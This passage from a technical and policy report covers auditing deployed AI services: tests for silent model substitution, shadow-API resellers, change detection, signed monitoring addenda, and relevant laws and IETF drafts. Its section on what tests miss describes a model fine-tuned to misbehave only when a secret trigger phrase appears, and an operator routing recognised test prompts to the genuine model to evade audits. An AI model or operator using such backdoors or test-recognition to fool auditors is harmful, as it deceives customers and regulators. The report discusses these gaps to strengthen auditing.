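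The older methods also look weaker under stricter conditions. Mei and colleagues set the alarm thresholds of Gao's test and the rank-based test high enough to tolerate the same honest variation. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a 10% substitution. Cai and colleagues tried Gao's test on 8-bit copies of smaller models and found power below 20%. Gao's median power of 77% therefore does not reliably predict how well the test would work on a particular service.

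A positive result can still be informative. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models in places where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Of the 24 model endpoints they tested, 11 failed an identity check based on the style of the answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of substitution or of intent to deceive.

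### What these tests miss

A test may miss fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples and detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the data. But this was ordinary training that changed the model's behaviour broadly. A model trained to misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase can answer all other requests almost as before, so a few hundred test prompts without the phrase are unlikely to reveal the change.

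The operator can also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe how a service could compare incoming requests with known test questions and send any matches to the genuine model. A test that asks the same colour question 50 times from one account is easy to recognise. Auditors should use secret, ordinary-looking prompts, send each one once, and spread them over several accounts and days. Mei's tests and the rank-based test suit this approach because they need only one answer per prompt. The safest test data are probably real conversations that customers have agreed to share, because the operator answered them before anyone chose them for a test.

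An auditor who finds a difference also can't tell from the difference alone what caused it. The operator may have changed the model, the system prompt or a filter, or an engineer may have introduced a bug. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, a service that openly added its own system prompt to the declared model triggered the alarm 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones. An auditor should therefore compare the service with a copy of the whole declared system, including its prompt and filters, rather than with the model alone.

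If the weights are secret, the auditor may have only the developer's own service as a reference, and comparing against it can't expose a substitution by the developer. The auditor can still compare the service's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, a tiny change in the model can change which one it returns. To find these prompts, they send many random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. On most of the services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Later checks need only a few tokens each and cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

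An auditor could record this baseline during the audit, while testing the service customers use, and then compare the service against it every week. The method can also detect harmless changes, such as a new GPU driver, so it is best used to decide when to investigate. It can't show whether the service was running the declared model when the baseline was recorded.

### Adding the results to the audit report

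A check applies only to the period in which it took place. Zhang and colleagues note that a service that passes may behave differently later. The auditor should therefore leave the original report unchanged and sign a dated addendum after each round of checks:

```json
{
  "type": "monitoring-addendum",
  "auditor": "Example Auditor Ltd",
  "number": 3,
  "signed_on": "2027-01-18",
  "declaration": { "sha256": "h_D" },
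  "audit_report": { "sha256": "h_A" },
  "previous_addendum": { "sha256": "h_M" },
  "period": ["2027-01-11", "2027-01-15"],
  "checks": [
    {
      "method": "Replay of logged requests chosen at random",
      "sample": 200,
      "result": "All matched",
      "limit": "Up to 1.5% of logged answers could still differ"
    },
    {
      "method": "Two-sample test with secret prompts",
      "sample": 200,
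      "result": "No difference found",
      "false_alarm_rate": 0.001,
      "power": {
        "different model, all requests": 0.99,
        "different model, 10% of requests": 0.40,
        "4-bit copy, all requests": 0.02
      }
    }
  ],
  "evidence": { "salted_sha256": "h_E" }
}
```

The power figures are invented, but a real addendum needs such figures because "no difference found" means little without them. In this example, the second check would almost certainly have detected a complete switch to another model, but it gives no assurance about a 4-bit copy. h_E is a salted digest of the prompts and answers, so the auditor can show them to a regulator or a second auditor if someone disputes the result.

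The false-alarm rate has to be low because the auditor repeats the test. At 5% per test, an honest operator tested every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). At 0.1% per test, the chance is about 5%, but the auditor needs more requests to keep the same power.

After an alarm, the auditor should repeat the test with new prompts and ask the operator what has changed. If the difference persists and the operator can't explain it, the addendum should say "difference found, cause unknown". If the operator admits to a change that the declaration's rules treat as material, the auditor should mark the affected verdicts as no longer applying to the running service.

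The auditor should state in the original report how often it will run checks, number the addenda and register each one in the transparency log, so that readers can tell if one is missing. The exact days should stay secret, or the operator could switch back to the declared model just for the test. A favourable addendum shouldn't extend a verdict's expiry date. If the original audit confirmed an accuracy figure until February, a check in January that the model is unchanged doesn't show that its answers will still be correct in March.

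## What laws and proposed standards ask for

Many operators will sign a declaration or pay for an audit only if a law, a customer or an insurer demands it. Existing laws require some parts of a linked declaration and audit report, but none of the laws described here requires an auditor to record the declaration's digest. The laws differ in whether the operator has to make a declaration, whether an outsider has to audit the system, whether anyone has to sign, how the documents identify the audited version, and who may see the result.

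### The EU's declaration of conformity

The EU AI Act requires a signed declaration for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as recruiting staff or assessing whether people are creditworthy, and safety components of products listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must sign the declaration. A lender that buys a credit-scoring system doesn't have to sign one unless it rebrands or substantially modifies the system, which makes the lender the provider.

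The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the provider to draw up an "EU declaration of conformity" for each system, keep it up to date and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. The declaration may be machine-readable, physical or electronically signed. By drawing it up, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V* lists the contents. The declaration has to give the system's name and type, "any additional unambiguous reference" that makes it traceable, the provider's name and address, and the standards it relies on. Someone must sign it and state their name and function. The main claim is that the system meets the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

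The EU AI Act's declaration of conformity is much less precise than a declaration that lists the digests of the weights, prompt and filters. Two versions of a system with the same name and type can share a declaration of conformity, and an ink signature on paper is enough. Technical details are in separate documentation that authorities can inspect but the public can't. For most Annex III systems, the provider must also upload a copy of the declaration to a publicly searchable EU database. Systems for policing and migration go into a restricted section.

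### When an outsider checks the system

Most Annex III systems don't need an outside audit. Under Article 43, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so a credit-scoring system can have a signed declaration even if no outsider has examined it. Biometric systems are the exception. Unless the provider has fully applied the official EU standards, it needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to assess products.

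Annex I products follow the assessment procedures in existing product law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, clarifies that a high-risk AI component doesn't automatically require the manufacturer to use a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on official standards instead if product law allows it.

Annex VII describes what a notified body does when it assesses an AI system under the Act's own procedure. The body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and it can run its own tests. It can demand access to the training data and, if other ways of checking have proved insufficient, to the trained model and its parameters. Most evaluators in the study by Staufer and colleagues reported worse access than this. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate with its conclusions, any conditions,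 and the data needed to identify the system.

The provider then names the notified body in the declaration of conformity and cites its certificate by reference number, which links the two documents. A reader can ask the notified body whether the certificate is genuine, but can't tell from the number whether the provider has changed the system or its description since the assessment.

The documents also come in the opposite order from the scheme described earlier, in which the auditor signs after the operator. Because the declaration of conformity has to cite the certificate, the certificate comes first and can't contain the declaration's digest. A provider could still get a proper link by using a separate technical declaration D:

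1. The provider signs D, which lists the digests of the system's parts.
2. The notified body examines the system, computes h_D and includes it in the certificate's identification data.
3. The provider puts h_D into the declaration of conformity as the "additional unambiguous reference", next to the certificate number.

Both official documents would then identify exactly the same description. The current wording of Annexes V and VII seems to allow this, so the EU would not have to amend the Act.

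The Act also affects who assesses AI systems. For some systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model, the amending regulation makes the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment before sale, so the provider can't choose its assessor. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these services contains an AI system, the regulation makes those audits one of the starting points for assessing the system.

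### Changes to the system and the new dates

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system has gone on sale or into use, that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count.

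The rule resembles the change rules in a good declaration. Its weakness is that a provider that assesses itself also decides whether its change was substantial. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

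A recorded digest can expose a modification that the provider never mentioned and that the system's name and type would not reveal. If an inspector finds that the weights no longer match the recorded h_W, the provider has to explain why it didn't repeat the assessment.

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council postponed them when technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, which moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the postponed uses include credit assessment.

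Notified bodies approved under existing product laws may assess high-risk AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for Annex I products begin. A body that wants to continue will need approval under the AI Act. A shortage of approved bodies could cause another delay.

A chatbot that answers questions about loans but doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness is probably not high-risk. Its provider still has to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. This duty comes from Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

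### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an audit but no declaration. It covers software that substantially assists decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop or distribute the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although one of them usually pays for the audit.

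The employer must publish a summary of the results and the tool's "distribution date", which the city's rules define as the date the employer began using the tool. A vendor could therefore replace the model several times without changing the date. Neither the employer nor the auditor has to sign the summary, and the full report can stay private. The audit may also use data from other employers' applicants in some circumstances, so even a recent summary may reveal little about how the tool treats this employer's own applicants.

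For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. The researchers couldn't determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. An employer that posted no audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be ignoring the law.

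Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place.

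A mandatory declaration would remove much of the ambiguity in the student investigators' results. If every large employer had to name its hiring software in a signed statement, or declare that it used none the law covers, a missing audit would be easy to spot. It would also be easier to punish an employer for a false statement than for publishing nothing. The audits.json proposal makes published reports easier to find, but it can't show whether an employer that publishes nothing should have published a report.

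### State laws, the White House accord and the UK roadmap

Three US states passed measures on third-party audits of frontier models (the most capable AI models) in 2026. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on some of these measures, summarises them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest, requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and setting rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a safety framework and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model.

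The transparency report is the closest equivalent to a declaration in these state laws. A developer may release several models between two annual audits, so readers need to know which reports the auditor examined. The audit report could list the digest of every transparency report from that year, along with the auditor's verdict on each.

California and Virginia deal mainly with auditors. California's SB 813 starts work on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a state register and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. The register could also publish each auditor's public key, giving relying parties an official place to look it up. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

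The voluntary White House accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders check those controls, according to Desai. A company's own teams then fix any problems under the supervision of an independent board committee. The audit therefore mainly covers the company's internal processes. A developer could pass while the model that customers use changes every few weeks, so customers would still need a separate report on the deployed version.

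Commercial schemes may come closer to that. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines a conventional examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. If each quarterly result contained the digest of the declaration then in force, customers could follow the system from one version to the next.

The UK government has chosen to develop the market for AI audits before requiring them. Its assurance roadmap, published in September 2025, proposes a voluntary code of ethics for AI auditors, a description of the skills they need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new auditing methods. The government considered accrediting audit firms but thought it was too early. The guidance on information could include a rule that auditors must receive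 the files they are to hash, not just a list of digests from the operator.

| Regime | Declaration | Outside audit | Signature | How it identifies the version | Who may see the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only for some biometric systems and products | Provider signs, on paper or electronically | Name, type, other reference, certificate number | Authorities, and usually the public for Annex III systems |
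| New York City | No | Yes, yearly | None required | Date the employer began using the tool | Public sees a summary |
| Illinois | Transparency report for each new or modified frontier model | Yes, yearly | No rule reported | No rule reported | The law sets publication rules |
| White House accord | None reported | Yes, but voluntary | No rule reported | No rule reported | Board committee; no public access reported |
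| UK roadmap | No | No | None | None | No requirement |

A required audit can still be unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what the assessors intend.

### Four proposed formats

None of these laws prescribes a data format for linking a declaration to an audit. Several people have proposed formats for related records as Internet-Drafts. Anyone may submit an individual draft, which the IETF publishes online without endorsing. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it or the IETF takes it further. RFC 9943, the transparency log standard by Birkholz and colleagues, has a different status because an IETF working group developed it and the IETF approved it.

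The file names of a working group's drafts begin with "draft-ietf". The four drafts below are individual drafts, so their file names begin with "draft" and an author's surname. Reilly's register of AI systems and the audits.json proposal are also individual drafts.

**A verification object for company governance.** Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, proposes a record that combines a company's claims about how it governs its AI with an outsider's assessment of the evidence. The outsider, called an issuing partner, can't have supplied, integrated or operated the AI systems it assesses. It gives the company one of three maturity levels in each of eight areas, which range from keeping an inventory of AI systems to handling incidents:

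- Documented: the policies exist, with evidence covering at least three months.
- Operational: staff apply the policies and handle exceptions, with at least six months of evidence.
- Adversarial-ready: the controls withstand attacks and failures, with at least twelve months of evidence.

The overall level is the lowest of the eight levels "unless otherwise asserted". That exception could let a company that badly neglects one area advertise a higher overall level, so readers should look at all eight.

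Of the four records, only Hillier's contains both an operator's claims and an independent party's conclusions about them. But its required fields include no signature from either. The issuer hashes the record, the partner's identity and the time, and anchors the result in a public ledger. Since an anchor doesn't identify the author, an impostor could anchor a record that names a respected audit firm, and only the keeper of the draft's public registry might notice.

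The draft's requirements are also circular, because the record must contain the identifier of its anchor and the anchor must contain a hash of the record. A ledger usually assigns the identifier only after receiving the hash, so the issuer would have to leave the identifier field out when computing the hash. The draft doesn't specify this, and two programmers could easily solve the problem in incompatible ways.

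Hillier also requires that the same claims and evidence always produce the same record. An outsider can't test this from the draft alone, because it leaves out the scoring method. The record concerns a company's governance as a whole, and Hillier states that it doesn't address whether the AI systems are correct or safe.

*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) covers AI agents, which take actions such as making bookings. The operator's control software enforces rules on the agent, logs what happens, and signs a summary at the end of each session. The operator can give an external auditor temporary access to some of these records, and the auditor compiles them into an "audit package".

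The package has no field for findings, although its name suggests an audit report. The control software signs the package with its own key, and the auditor appears only as an identifier. The signature therefore confirms which records the auditor received, but not what the auditor concluded or whether the auditor agreed to be named. An auditor could add a signature by registering the package in a transparency log as its issuer, but the draft makes this optional.

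Sato defines the rules for digests more carefully. The first party to describe an action converts the description to canonical form with JCS and computes the digest, and later parties copy that value to avoid mismatches. An auditor of a declaration has to compute the digest independently, but can avoid mismatches by hashing the exact bytes it received.

The draft has changed quickly. In Sato's May 2026 version, the rules for signing session records fixed the order of the keys and removed whitespace, but didn't say how to write numbers. An independent check at an IETF hackathon later found three ambiguities in how to build a Merkle tree from the records. The rewritten rules also had a flaw, probably because they filled incomplete rows by repeating the last digest. That method gives the lists (a, b, c) and (a, b, c, c) the same root, so someone can add a duplicate record unnoticed. By August,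 Sato had replaced it with the method used for website certificates.

Sato also states that the format satisfies the traceability requirements in Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act. But that paragraph sets logging rules for remote biometric identification, and a statement in an Internet-Draft doesn't establish legal compliance. An operator should get legal advice before relying on the claim.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a more general design for recording what agents did. In its example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To find out which agent was at fault, an auditor needs matching records from all of them.

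The first version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) has four types of record, which cover conversations, actions, the delegation of authority, and changes in what an agent is allowed to do. An auditing service, ideally independent of the agent's operator, signs the records and enters them in a transparency log. The auditor reads them afterwards, but none of the four types is meant for the auditor's own findings. The design doesn't protect against a service that refuses to record what happened, or against collusion among all the parties.

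These records would complement a declaration rather than replace it. If an operator declares that its agent can't spend more than a certain amount, an auditor could compare that limit with the recorded actions and put the result in a separate signed report.

**Receipts for AI-generated content.** *A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts* (Dawkins, 2026) defines log entries for the EU AI Act's disclosure duties. An operator can record that it generated a particular text or image, that a person reviewed a text, or that it told a user they were talking to an AI system. The operator signs every entry, and the profile defines no role for an auditor.

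The entry identifies the generated content by its SHA-256 digest but the AI system only by an identifier such as "openai/gpt-4o/2024-11-20", so it can't show which system prompt or filters produced the content. The review entry contains a digest of the original entry, much as an audit report contains h_D, but the same company has to issue both. If the company claims that a reviewer edited the text substantially, the new text must have a different digest. This catches only a company that changed nothing, because even deleting one comma changes the digest.

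| Draft | What it records | Operator's signature | Independent auditor's signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hillier | A company's claims and an outsider's assessment | Not required | Not required |
| Sato | An agent's sessions | Yes, from control software | No field; possible through a separate log entry |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Conversations, actions and permissions | Agents may sign their own records | No record type for findings |
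| Dawkins | Generated content, reviews and notices to users | Yes | No |

None of the four, as written, would carry both an operator's signed declaration and an independent auditor's signed findings. Hillier's format needs the smallest change. The company could sign its claims first, and the partner could then sign an assessment containing the digest of those claims. An operator and an auditor don't have to wait for this change, because RFC 9943 already lets each register a signed statement about the same system. They only have to agree on the statements' fields, including one for h_D.

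There is little sign that anyone uses the four formats. Neither Hillier nor Dawkins names an operator or auditor that has adopted theirs, and Dawkins's draft expired on 25 November 2026. Someone besides Sato tested part of Sato's design at the hackathon, which is useful but far from routine use.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's work has had the most visible support. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a meeting to form a working group, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents. They expected about 100 people to attend. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, but Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised draft in September.
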